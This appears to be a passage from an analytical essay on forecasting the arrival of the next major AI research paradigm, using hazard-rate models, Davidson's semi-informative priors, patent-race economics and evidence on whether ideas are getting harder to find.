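S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

After a wait of length t, the hazard rate is (κ/τ)(t/τ)^(κ−1), where τ sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is above 1, it rises during the wait, and a driver can be overdue. If κ is below 1, it falls, and the expected remaining wait grows as time passes, as it does under Lindy's law.

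Here are the chances of an arrival within the next five years for three shapes, all with an average gap of 5.6 years:

| Shape κ | Just after an arrival | After a 2-year wait | After a 9-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hazard falls) | 74% | 52% | 36% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 (hazard rises) | 47% | 68% | 94% |

Two years after test-time reasoning, the three shapes give fairly similar forecasts, but they would differ widely if no new driver had arrived by 2033. By then, a forecaster who assumed κ = 2 would be almost certain that a driver was about to appear, while one who assumed κ = 0.5 would have cut the chance to about a third.

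The past dates don't establish whether the shape parameter κ is above or below 1. In a constant-rate process, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average. The short list has gaps of seven, five and two years, with a standard deviation about half their average, which suggests κ above 1. The long list includes gaps of 43 years and two years, and the standard deviation of its gaps is 1.2 times their average, which suggests κ below 1. Neither is strong evidence. A constant-rate process would produce three gaps at least as even as the short list's about 23% of the time.

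Even with plenty of data, the Weibull may be the wrong family. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) used it to study how long facts in a database last before newer ones replace them. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, fitted better in every experiment. Its hazard rises to a peak and then falls, so if a driver had not arrived by the peak, its chance of arriving in any given year would decline from then on. The paper explains that pooling items with different typical lifetimes can produce something close to a log-normal, even when each item follows its own Weibull. A list that mixes large and small advances may have the same problem.

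### What individual forecasters expect

Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. He concedes that easy ideas may run out, but says that fields usually recruit enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He expects the next paradigm sooner than the law suggests because AI has recruited researchers at an unprecedented pace and AI systems may soon join the work. Lindy's law isn't strictly an upper bound, since under it the wait has a 50% chance of exceeding nine years. If recruitment only kept the time between advances constant, a constant rate would be a better model than Lindy's law.

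He forecasts AGI separately. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The Lindy dates for a successor to the transformer, at the same probabilities, are 2029, 2035 and 2053. He thinks AGI could come before the next paradigm because the current one may be enough to reach it, an expectation he bases mainly on trends such as METR's time horizons.

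In about 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used past dates to forecast the next advance like the transformer. He believed deep learning was roughly one transformer-sized advance away from human-level AI. The transformer had come about five years into the deep learning wave, sooner than the ten to fifteen years he expected from earlier waves, and another five years had passed since. By simple extrapolation, the next advance was due or even slightly late. He gave human-level AI a 20% to 30% chance of arriving in about five years, and said another year or two without such an advance would make him expect a much longer wait. He also thought the next advance would be harder than the last, and that a single fast transition was weak evidence of a fast pace.

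A hazard that rises and then falls describes this argument better than either simple Weibull shape does. Wentworth's forecast is also hard to score. Test-time reasoning arrived two years later, but it's debatable whether it counts as a transformer-sized advance by his standard. He had already declined to count image-generating diffusion models, because they didn't open up whole new classes of application.

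Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, expects AGI to come from a paradigm closer to the human brain than to language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that this is "probably 5–25 years" away, though he says nobody really knows. His main evidence is the human cortex, which proves that there is a powerful learning algorithm nobody has worked out. One objection is that someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases.

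These examples show that an idea can stay hidden for a long time, which is as much a reason to expect a long wait as a short one. Using only the fact that no brain-like paradigm has arrived since 1956, Lindy's law would give a median wait of another 70 years and a 26% chance of arrival within 25 years. Byrnes's range depends on his view of neuroscience, including his belief that getting from a promising version to a superhuman one will take very little work.

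Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a lower estimate in response to the view that there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within a decade if language models fall short. He puts the chance of AGI at around 20% over the decade after the current wave of progress fizzles, if it does. This is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.022 a year, about an eighth of the rate for drivers on the short list. Some of that difference is expected because AGI is a much harder target than another driver.

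Greenblatt's reasons are mainly the falling cost of experiments and growing investment in AI research, rather than past dates. He estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later, so researchers could then afford many experiments at that scale. If he is right, the hazard rate depends on how much research people can afford to do, which can't be measured from dates alone.

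## Does more research effort bring the next driver sooner?

The simplest way to put research into a hazard model is to let the arrival rate depend on how much research people are doing at the time:

h(t) = c · R(t)^η

R(t) is the research effort in year t, which might be measured in researchers, money or computing power, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent η (eta) is the effort elasticity, so a 1% rise in effort raises the hazard rate by about η percent.

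If the exponent η is 1, doubling research effort doubles the arrival rate and halves the average wait. If η is 0.5, doubling effort raises the rate by only 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort. An exponent below 1 is likely if researchers often duplicate each other's work. If η is 0, effort has no effect and the rate stays constant, as in the simplest forecasts based on the dates of past drivers.

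*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses an exponent of 0.5 for the pace of AI research during a takeoff. In that model, computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles only once a year. But the 0.5 is an assumption, and it applies to steady progress, which may respond to effort differently from the arrival of new drivers.

### Patent races and creative destruction

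Economists first used arrival rates of this kind to study patent races. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several firms compete for one invention, and the first to find it takes the whole prize. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start, which fixes its hazard rate from then on. Returns may increase at small budgets, but beyond some size each extra dollar adds less to the rate than the one before.

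In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption of Loury's model, so that firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as one of them wins. Each firm then spends more on research when more rivals enter, whereas in Loury's model each firm spends less.

Both models assume that firms search independently, so their rates add up. A lab with rate r has a chance e^(−rt) of finding nothing by time t. The chance that N such labs all find nothing is e^(−Nrt), which is the survival function for a rate of Nr. The elasticity therefore depends on whether extra money goes to existing labs or new ones. Suppose a lab's rate grows with the square root of its budget. Doubling every lab's budget raises the total rate by 41%, but spending the same extra money on an equal number of new labs doubles it. The doubling is too optimistic for AI, because labs hire from each other and read the same papers, so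 a new lab's search overlaps with those of existing labs.

The rate is memoryless because it depends only on a firm's current spending, so a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to the invention than one that has just started and spends the same. This is reasonable if research resembles buying lottery tickets, but less so if failed experiments narrow down where the answer could be. Later race models, such as those of Christopher Harris and John Vickers, let a firm's progress accumulate. The memoryless version remained in use partly because its mathematics is much easier.

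*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, extends the single race to an endless series of races. In its simplest version, innovations arrive at a Poisson rate of λn, where n is the number of researchers and λ is their productivity, so η is 1. Each innovation raises the economy's productivity by the same proportion and gives the innovator a monopoly that lasts until the next innovation. The hundredth innovation is as easy to find as the first. Whether that holds for AI is the subject of the next section.

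In this model, though, research effort depends on how much research firms expect in the future. If they expect a lot, they expect to lose their monopolies sooner, so they do less research now.

### Ideas that are far apart

An arrival rate that treats all innovations alike can't distinguish a new driver from a small improvement. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) extends the Aghion–Howitt model to include this difference. In the extended model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas and choose how dissimilar those ideas are. Combining more dissimilar ideas succeeds less often but adds more to knowledge when it works.

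The total arrival rate in their model is

H = N × ψ × p(d) / ξ(N)

N is the number of research firms and d is the distance between the ideas they try to combine. The success rate p(d) falls as d grows. The congestion term ξ(N) accounts for firms getting in each other's way. In the simulations it equals N^δ, with δ between 0 and 1, so the total rate grows as N^(1−δ). In the notation used here, η is 1 − δ. Bazzichi and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that it lies between 0 and 1.

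The remaining term, ψ, makes the hazard depend on how distant the ideas behind the last innovation were from one another, since a surprising combination opens up more new research than an obvious one. The time since that innovation still has no effect on the hazard.

In this model, the average growth rate of knowledge is the arrival rate times the logarithm of the step size. Ten small innovations in five years, each adding 10%, therefore produce the same growth as one innovation that multiplies knowledge by 2.6. Only the large innovation would count as a new driver. A forecaster who looked only at the trend couldn't tell which kind of progress had produced it.

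Extra research may also go into safer projects that are less likely to produce a driver. When AI takes over more research tasks, it raises the success rate of all combinations, and proportionally more for distant ones, so firms at first try more distant combinations. But innovations also start arriving faster, which shortens every monopoly, and under some conditions firms return to safer projects once automation passes a threshold. Innovations could then arrive faster overall while drivers become rarer.

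This reversal depends on the assumption that distant innovations open up more follow-up research than nearby ones. Without it, greater automation always makes firms aim further. The simulations also use invented parameter values, so they show that the reversal is possible but not how likely it is.

### Counting research instead of years

A forecaster can also account for effort by measuring time by the amount of research done instead of in calendar years. Davidson (2021) did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how much research people had done and whether AGI existed yet.

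The simplest version, described earlier, counts every year since 1956 as a failed trial. The full method also lets the forecaster choose the starting date, what counts as a trial, and the first-trial probability, p. A further choice is the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how firmly the forecaster holds to p as failures mount up. After n failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

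v / (v/p + n)

This can be read as a count of successes and trials. Before research begins, the forecaster imagines having seen v successes in v/p trials, a success rate of p. Each real failure then adds one trial.

With v = 1, p = 1/300 and a trial for each year since 1956, the 64 failures up to 2020 lower the chance for the next year to 1/364. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. This is Lindy's law with 299 imaginary years added to the 64 real ones.

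The number of virtual successes, v, matters more when p is large. Starting from p = 1/100, fifty failures cut the estimate to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thought the first change was much too big and the last much too small, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

A trial doesn't have to be a year. His second definition is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. It comes from a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology A grows according to

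dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant (not the congestion term above), and φ is below 1. In the solution, each 1% rise in total researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that each such rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in researcher-years does too.

He set p for these smaller trials by comparing AI with research in general. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and he chose p so that if AI research had grown at that rate, counting researcher-years would give the same forecast as counting calendar years. On his preferred measure, AI research grew by about 11% a year, so each year contains about ten trials instead of four. This raises his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

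His third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to train any system so far. Because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, he expected a great many trials before 2036, which gave 15%.

| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
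| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts counting in about 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain. This removes most of the failures, which greatly improves the fit of a high p but barely changes that of a low p.

For his central forecast of 8%, Davidson starts with equal weight on the three definitions and 10% on the possibility that AGI can't be built, then adjusts the weights for how unlikely the failures so far are under each definition. His low estimate of 1% uses p = 1/1000 and puts most weight on calendar years. His high estimate of 18% uses p = 1/100 and a late start, and puts most weight on the effort-based definitions.

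These forecasts were made in March 2021, and some of their inputs are out of date. For the computing definition, he gave roughly equal weight to a cautious assumption that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 and an aggressive one that it would cost $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Replacing the cautious assumption with a higher one would raise the 15% estimate.

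If research effort grows at a steady percentage, the formula h = cR^η makes the hazard rate rise forever, as long as η is positive. Under Davidson's definition, which counts researcher-years, the same growth gives the same number of trials every year, so the rate stays constant apart from what forecasters learn from failure. A sudden doubling of research doubles the rate at first, but the effect fades. Suppose drivers arrived at 0.18 a year, and AI research doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 11% a year. The rate would jump to 0.36 but fall to 0.24 after about seven years, because each new researcher-year would be a smaller share of a larger total. The definition assumes that later progress takes more work.

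Davidson also points out that his results wouldn't change if doubling the number of researchers less than doubled progress. With steady growth, such diminishing returns cut the number of trials by the same proportion in AI as in the comparison field, so they cancel out. We therefore can't estimate η from his forecast.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson's forecast depends more on p than on any other choice he makes. If trials are calendar years starting in 1956, with one virtual success, p = 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while p = 1/3000 gives 0.5%. Epoch AI makes the same point in its guide to the report, and notes that different comparison cases would change the conclusions a lot.

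He used four groups of comparison cases. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed eleven, with a median completion time of 75 years, and took a conservative estimate of 1/300 from them. Mathematical conjectures, which he considered least relevant, gave about 1/170, roughly the chance that an open conjecture is settled in a given year. The other two groups, inventions that transformed society and technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, gave only upper limits of about 1/130 and 1/100. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

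One objection is that Davidson picked the wrong cases. His reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and most of these would give a much lower p. His list of eleven technologies also contains only successes, which makes success look more common than it is, so he lowered his conservative estimate to allow for this. Davidson accepts that all his arguments for p are weak and that someone could reasonably choose a value at least three times higher or lower than his.

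One objection is that the same method would predict the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that p should be far lower for both, because no serious scientific field is working on either. People have also searched for the philosopher's stone for centuries, so there are many more failures, and the case that it is impossible is much stronger.

Another complaint is that the method gives AGI its best odds of arriving in the first year, 1957, when it had essentially no chance. He replies that forecasters who care about this can use models that require several steps to be completed before AGI arrives. The models of this kind that he tried start with far lower odds. After about fifty years, though, their odds are within a factor of two of the simple version's, if both give the same chance of success in the first hundred years. He discusses this at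 greater length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

The strongest objection here is that p may barely change when the target does. Davidson admits that his judgments probably wouldn't change for a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI. A new driver is a much easier target than AGI, so his p would be far too low for it. Suppose a forecaster counts calendar years from 2010, with one virtual success and the three arrivals on the short list. The chance of a new driver next year is then (1 + 3)/(1/p + 17). At his central p of 1/300, this is 1.3%, and the chance within five years is only 6%. At p = 1/10, it is 14.8% for next year and 53% within five years, close to the 54% from the scale-free prior. Three drivers in seventeen years would be extremely unlikely if p were 1/300, so drivers were probably never that hard to find.

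The arguments for an upper limit on p are better. If a forecaster starts with p = 1/10 and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance of impossibility to 67%. Davidson found this implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep p below 1/20. In the other direction, he argued that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, because 64 years of failure isn't enough evidence to lower the estimate that far.

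### How fast is research effort growing?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent estimates of the inputs to AI research. Total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

Labs use most of their research computing for work other than the training runs that produce their products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Others have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing. Davidson's third definition counts only the largest training run, so it misses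 most of the effort. He said he would rather have counted all the computing used for AI research, but it was harder to measure.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assembled a series for OpenAI's research computing from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. The series includes experiments as well as training runs, and it shows computing growing at a roughly constant exponential rate. But it covers only one company and leaves out the computing that AI systems use when they help with research.

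| Series | Measured growth | Main problem as a measure of R(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading labs | 2- to 3-fold a year, 2023–2025 | Includes people who aren't researchers |
| AI papers | 11.4% a year over two decades to 2019 | Out of date, and AI tools now inflate output |
| Research spending | No series over time | Prices of chips and researchers move differently |
| OpenAI's research computing | Roughly constant exponential growth, 2018–2025 | One company |
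| All AI chips | About 3.3-fold a year | Includes chips that serve customers |

Davidson took the figure for papers from the *AI Index 2019*, and the figures from his other sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year. Papers have since become a worse measure of effort. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research finding that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5%. If AI researchers are responding similarly, the number of papers could rise sharply without more people looking for new ideas.

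Spending is an imperfect measure of research effort because computing gets cheaper and researchers don't, so a dollar buys a changing mixture of the two. Cunningham and colleagues suggest subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending, which gives the average growth of the inputs, weighted by each one's share of the budget.

A rough calculation for the leading labs could use the estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model, which gives staff a weight of one third and computing two thirds. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, effort grows threefold a year. Equal weights would give 2.9-fold, so the choice of weights hardly matters here. It would matter more if the two growth rates differed more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report computing as a share of their research spending, which would supply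 the weights. The paper argues that this would be easy because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

Even with good data, a weighted average of researchers and computing doesn't show how the two work together. If researchers can do little without chips to run experiments on, hiring alone will hardly raise the arrival rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far computing can replace researchers was inconclusive.

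### Which series belongs in the formula?

The elasticity η is hard to interpret without knowing which measure of research effort it refers to, because effort has grown much faster at the leading labs than across the whole field. If R(t) is field-wide effort, which grows 11% a year, and η is 1, the hazard rate rises 11% a year. If R(t) is effort at the leading labs, which triples each year, an η of 0.095 gives the same rise.

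With the slow series, the short list and the formula give believable forecasts. If c is set so that the model expects three arrivals between 2010 and today, the chance of a new driver within five years is 59% if η is 0, 78% if η is 0.5, and 92% if η is 1. So if effort matters, the chance is noticeably higher than under a constant rate, even at modest growth.

The same elasticities give implausible results with the fast series. Effort that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years. If η is 0.5, the hazard rate rises almost sixteenfold over that time, from 0.18 to 2.8 a year, or a new driver about every four months. Nothing in the record supports a rate that high. If lab effort does keep tripling, either η is far below 0.5 for that series or something else is holding the rate down. The growth in effort may not last, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes exponential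 growth in the main inputs as technically feasible until about 2030, but experts disagree about what happens after that.

In principle, the best choice for R(t) is the mixture that Cunningham and colleagues describe, measured across the whole field. It would combine researchers and the computing they use for experiments, weighted by cost, and leave out chips that serve customers. The measure needs to cover the whole field because the leading labs of 2026 didn't produce all the past drivers. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, and the transformer came from Google when OpenAI was a small non-profit.

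Nobody has published that series back to 2010. Until someone does, a field-wide count of researchers is the more defensible choice for fitting past arrivals, and Davidson's 11% is a reasonable estimate of its growth. It probably understates the recent rise in effort, since it leaves out both the recent hiring boom and the increase in computing per researcher. The lab figures overstate the rise in effort to find the next driver, because much of that money goes to improving the present one, and it isn't clear how much of it also helps to find the next.

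## Does each discovery make the next one harder?

If the hazard rate depends only on research effort, it rises as long as effort grows and soon reaches levels that the history of AI doesn't support. Such a model leaves out the possibility that researchers find the easy ideas first, so that the same effort produces fewer discoveries later. A model can include this effect by lowering the hazard rate with either the number of past discoveries or the amount of past effort. The two choices lead to similar long-run rates but different forecasts during a long wait for the next discovery.

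### A step down at each arrival

To count discoveries, add one factor to the formula for effort:

h(t) = c · R(t)^η · e^(−δN)

N is the number of drivers that have arrived so far, and δ (delta) is the difficulty step. Each arrival multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−δ). If δ is 0.95, every new driver cuts the rate for the next one by 61%. If δ is 0, discoveries don't affect each other.

The long-run behaviour is easiest to see in logarithms:

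ln h = ln c + η ln R − δN

If effort grows at a steady rate g, ln R rises by g each year, which pushes ln h up by ηg. Each arrival pulls ln h down by δ. When the hazard is high, drivers arrive quickly and pull it down. When it is low, years pass without a driver and growing effort lifts it again. Because ln h can't drift far in either direction, the pushes and pulls must cancel over a long period. The number of arrivals per year times δ must equal ηg, so

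long-run arrival rate = ηg/δ

Here g is the yearly change in the logarithm of effort. If effort grows 40% a year, g is ln 1.4, or about 0.34. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the long-run rate is then 0.177 drivers a year, or one every 5.6 years. At 10% growth, g is 0.095 and a driver arrives about every 20 years.

The step of 0.95 is chosen rather than measured, so that 40% annual growth in effort reproduces the short list's average of one driver every 5.6 years. A forecaster who thought, as Davidson did, that effort had grown by only 11% a year would need a step of about 0.29 to match the same record.

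With these numbers, if the hazard is 0.30 a year just before a driver arrives, it drops to 0.12 and then climbs by 18% a year, returning to 0.30 after 5.6 years. If the next driver takes ten years to arrive, the hazard has reached 0.62 by then, and the field really is overdue. If a second driver arrives immediately after the first, the hazard falls to 0.045 and takes more than eleven years to return to 0.30. Seismologists use the same kind of equation for earthquakes, because stress builds up along a fault and each earthquake releases some of it.

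The long-run rate does not depend on the constant c or on the level of effort. If AI research effort doubled overnight and then kept growing at 40% a year, the hazard rate would immediately rise by 41%. But effort growing at 40% a year doubles every two years anyway, so the field would only move two years ahead on the same path. Over the whole future, that would add about a third of a driver. Permanently raising the growth rate from 40% to 50% would shorten the average gap between drivers from 5.6 to 4.7 years.

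### Breaking a record

The economist Samuel Kortum counted effort instead. His *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) tries to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly level for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply. In his model, each research attempt is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and an attempt counts as an advance only if it beats every earlier one.

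If researchers have made K attempts so far, the next one has a 1/(K + 1) chance of being an advance, because each of the K + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best. That chance is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after ninety-nine. This holds for any pool, as long as the attempts are independent draws from it.

If researchers make R attempts a year, and each has a chance of about 1/K, the hazard rate is

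h(t) = R(t)/K(t)

which is current effort divided by cumulative effort. If effort has always grown at rate g, the sum of all past effort is R/g, so the hazard rate is R ÷ (R/g) = g. If effort has always been flat, cumulative effort after t years is R × t, and the hazard rate is 1/t. A field with a thousand researchers and a field with a million have the same chance of an advance if both are growing at the same rate.

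The chance of no record between two dates is the cumulative effort up to the earlier date divided by the cumulative effort up to the later one. If AI research keeps growing by 11% a year, cumulative effort will be 1.69 times as large in five years, so the chance of no record in that time is 1/1.69, or 59%, and the chance of at least one is 41%. If effort is constant, the chance of going another t years without a record after T years of research is T/(T + t). This is Lindy's law, but with time counted from the start of the field instead of from the last arrival.

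In his work on AGI, Davidson counts each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial, which rests on the same idea that only proportional increases in total effort matter. When success means setting a new record, Kortum's model also gives the chance of success per trial, which is about 1%.

| Growth of effort | Years between drivers, difficulty step of 0.95 and η = 0.5 | Years between records, Kortum's model |
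|---|---|---|
| None | Gaps keep lengthening | Gaps keep lengthening |
| 10% a year | 20 | 10 |
| 40% a year | 5.6 | 3 |
| Threefold a year | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Kortum's model gives shorter gaps because it counts every record, however small the improvement, while a driver has to be a large one. How often records are large depends on the pool. If an attempt exceeds x with probability x^(−θ) (a Pareto distribution), a new record is at least m times the old one with probability m^(−θ). For θ = 1, half of all records at least double the previous best, however high it already is. Counting only those records doubles the gaps in the last column, which brings them close to those in the column beside it.

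If the quality of ideas in the pool follows a bell curve instead of a Pareto distribution, very good ideas are much scarcer. Records still arrive at the same rate, but each beats the last by a smaller proportion, so large improvements would become rarer even with exponentially growing effort. Kortum's result that steady growth in research sustains steady growth in productivity depends on the Pareto distribution.

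The two models predict different hazards during a long wait for a new driver. If effort is growing, the difficulty-step model has the hazard rising until a driver arrives, while in Kortum's model it stays at g. If effort is flat, the hazard stays constant in the difficulty-step model but falls in Kortum's, because a record that has survived many attempts is probably a high one. The models therefore disagree about whether fruitless research makes a successor less likely or merely takes time, and there is no strong case for either. Kortum's model draws attempts from a fixed pool, but AI discoveries often change the pool. Reasoning training, for example, needs a language model good enough to write out useful steps, so it wasn't available before scaled transformers.

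### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in several American industries and in the whole economy. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, and defined research productivity as the yearly percentage growth in output divided by that number.

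The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end of the period, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in work on crop yields and in medical research.

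For chips, about 21 doublings raised the required research effort 18-fold, so each doubling required about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the hazard were proportional to effort, this would imply a difficulty step (δ) of about 0.13 per doubling. A driver with a step of 0.95 would then raise the required effort by as much as about seven doublings, or fourteen if the elasticity of the hazard with respect to effort is 0.5.

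One objection is to the use of percentages. If a fixed team adds the same number of transistors every year, its measured research productivity falls, because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger total. The team has become less productive only if one expects a constant number of researchers to produce exponential growth. The objection matters little for a hazard model, though, because doublings are countable events, as drivers are.

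Another objection is that the economy-wide figures measure ideas by total factor productivity, which is the output that economists can't explain by the amounts of labour and capital used. Alexey Guzey, an independent researcher, argued that nobody should use it to measure innovation, because it can fall in a recession even though no technology has been lost. Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a related point in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed American firms' patents over 45 years and concluded that firms are still good at turning research into patents, and that the link between patents and growth has stayed fairly stable. The long decline they found was in growth unrelated to patenting. These criticisms are strong for the 41-fold decline but much weaker for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly.

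A third possibility is that ideas stayed as easy to find but the researchers changed. A field that expands 18-fold probably can't keep recruiting people as able as its first few thousand, and more of them will duplicate each other's work. In the formula for drivers, that would mean a lower elasticity η instead of a larger step δ. This matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because if effort grew at rate g and advances came at rate a, the data determine only the ratio δ/η = g/a. An η of 0.5 with half the δ fits as well as an η of 1, and gives the same long-run rate of advances at any steady growth rate of effort.

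### Does recruitment keep the gaps constant?

The formula ηg/δ gives some support to Alexander's claim that recruitment usually keeps the time between advances about constant. If effort grows exponentially, the rate of advances settles at a constant level without anyone planning it, because effort keeps accumulating in a field that falls behind until its next advance.

The number of researchers has to keep growing exponentially to stop the gaps between discoveries from lengthening. If the field adds the same number of researchers every year, the growth rate g shrinks towards zero and the gaps lengthen.

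Moore's law fits Alexander's description almost perfectly, with an 18-fold increase in researchers and a nearly constant time between doublings. The wider economy doesn't fit as well. With 23 times the research effort and one forty-first of the research productivity, yearly growth from research would be 23/41, or 56%, of what it was in the 1930s. If the critics of total factor productivity are right, that fall may be partly an artefact of the measure. Even so, "usually" seems too strong when only one case clearly fits the rule.

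The AI record doesn't settle the question either. On the short list, the gaps between drivers were seven, five and two years. If effort grew by 11% a year throughout, it rose 2.1-fold during the first gap, 1.7-fold during the second and 1.2-fold during the third. If each discovery made the next one harder by the same factor, effort would have had to rise by a similar multiple in each gap, on average. So either drivers got easier to find, or effort was growing much faster by the end, or chance shortened the last gap. The hiring boom at the leading labs makes faster growth plausible. But the two-year gap also depends on counting human feedback as a driver in 2022.

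In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also expects AI's rapid recruitment to bring a new driver sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Under Kortum's model with 11% growth, the median wait for a record is 6.6 years, compared with nine under Alexander's version of Lindy's law. The difference is modest, and the 6.6-year figure counts small records as well as large ones. His case depends on the growth rate of the search for new paradigms, which may differ from that of AI work in general.

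### How quickly do software ideas run out?

Researchers have estimated how fast ideas get harder to find for AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much performance a given amount of computing buys. These estimates use a version of the Jones growth model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The proportional growth rate of software quality A is E^λ · A^(−β), where E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more labour, and β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder as the software gets better. For the growth rate to stay constant, the gains from extra labour have to offset the rising difficulty, so software quality must grow λ/β times as fast as labour. The same balance gives ηg/δ when improvements come as separate arrivals instead of continuously.

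Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for illustration only, which makes the ratio λ/β about 1.39. They credit these values to a working paper by Alan Chan and others. They also report one estimate, from a note in that paper, with a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio. The working paper's summary, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI as *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), cites what it calls preliminary evidence that AI systems doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

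The ratio measures how much extra effort a field needs, each time its output doubles, to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

| Field | Extra effort needed per doubling |
|---|---|
| Chip density | 14% |
| AI software, central estimate | 65% |
| AI software, 90% interval | 39% to 160% |
| American economy | More than 700% |

The last row uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate that β is about 3.1 for the economy when λ is 1. On these figures, new ideas become harder to find more quickly in software than they did in chips, but far more slowly than in the economy at large. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a compatible conclusion, that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows.

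The evidence underlying the working paper is thin. It builds on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who tried two ways of measuring research effort in a November 2025 article. One counts published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and gives central ratios above 1 in all three, with wide uncertainty. But a count of language papers misses contributions from neighbouring fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let a layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it and owe much to computer vision.

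Their other method uses OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. In natural-log units, research computing grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. With computing weighted at two thirds, research effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, or threefold. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. This method avoids counting papers, but it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true ratio is higher.

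Neither method observes software quality year by year. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and assumed steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. From one average, they could estimate the ratio λ/β but could hardly estimate the two exponents separately. That is probably why their estimate of λ is an implausible 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Research teams duplicate work and wait for each other's results, so a figure below 1 seems much more likely. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

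### From small improvements to drivers

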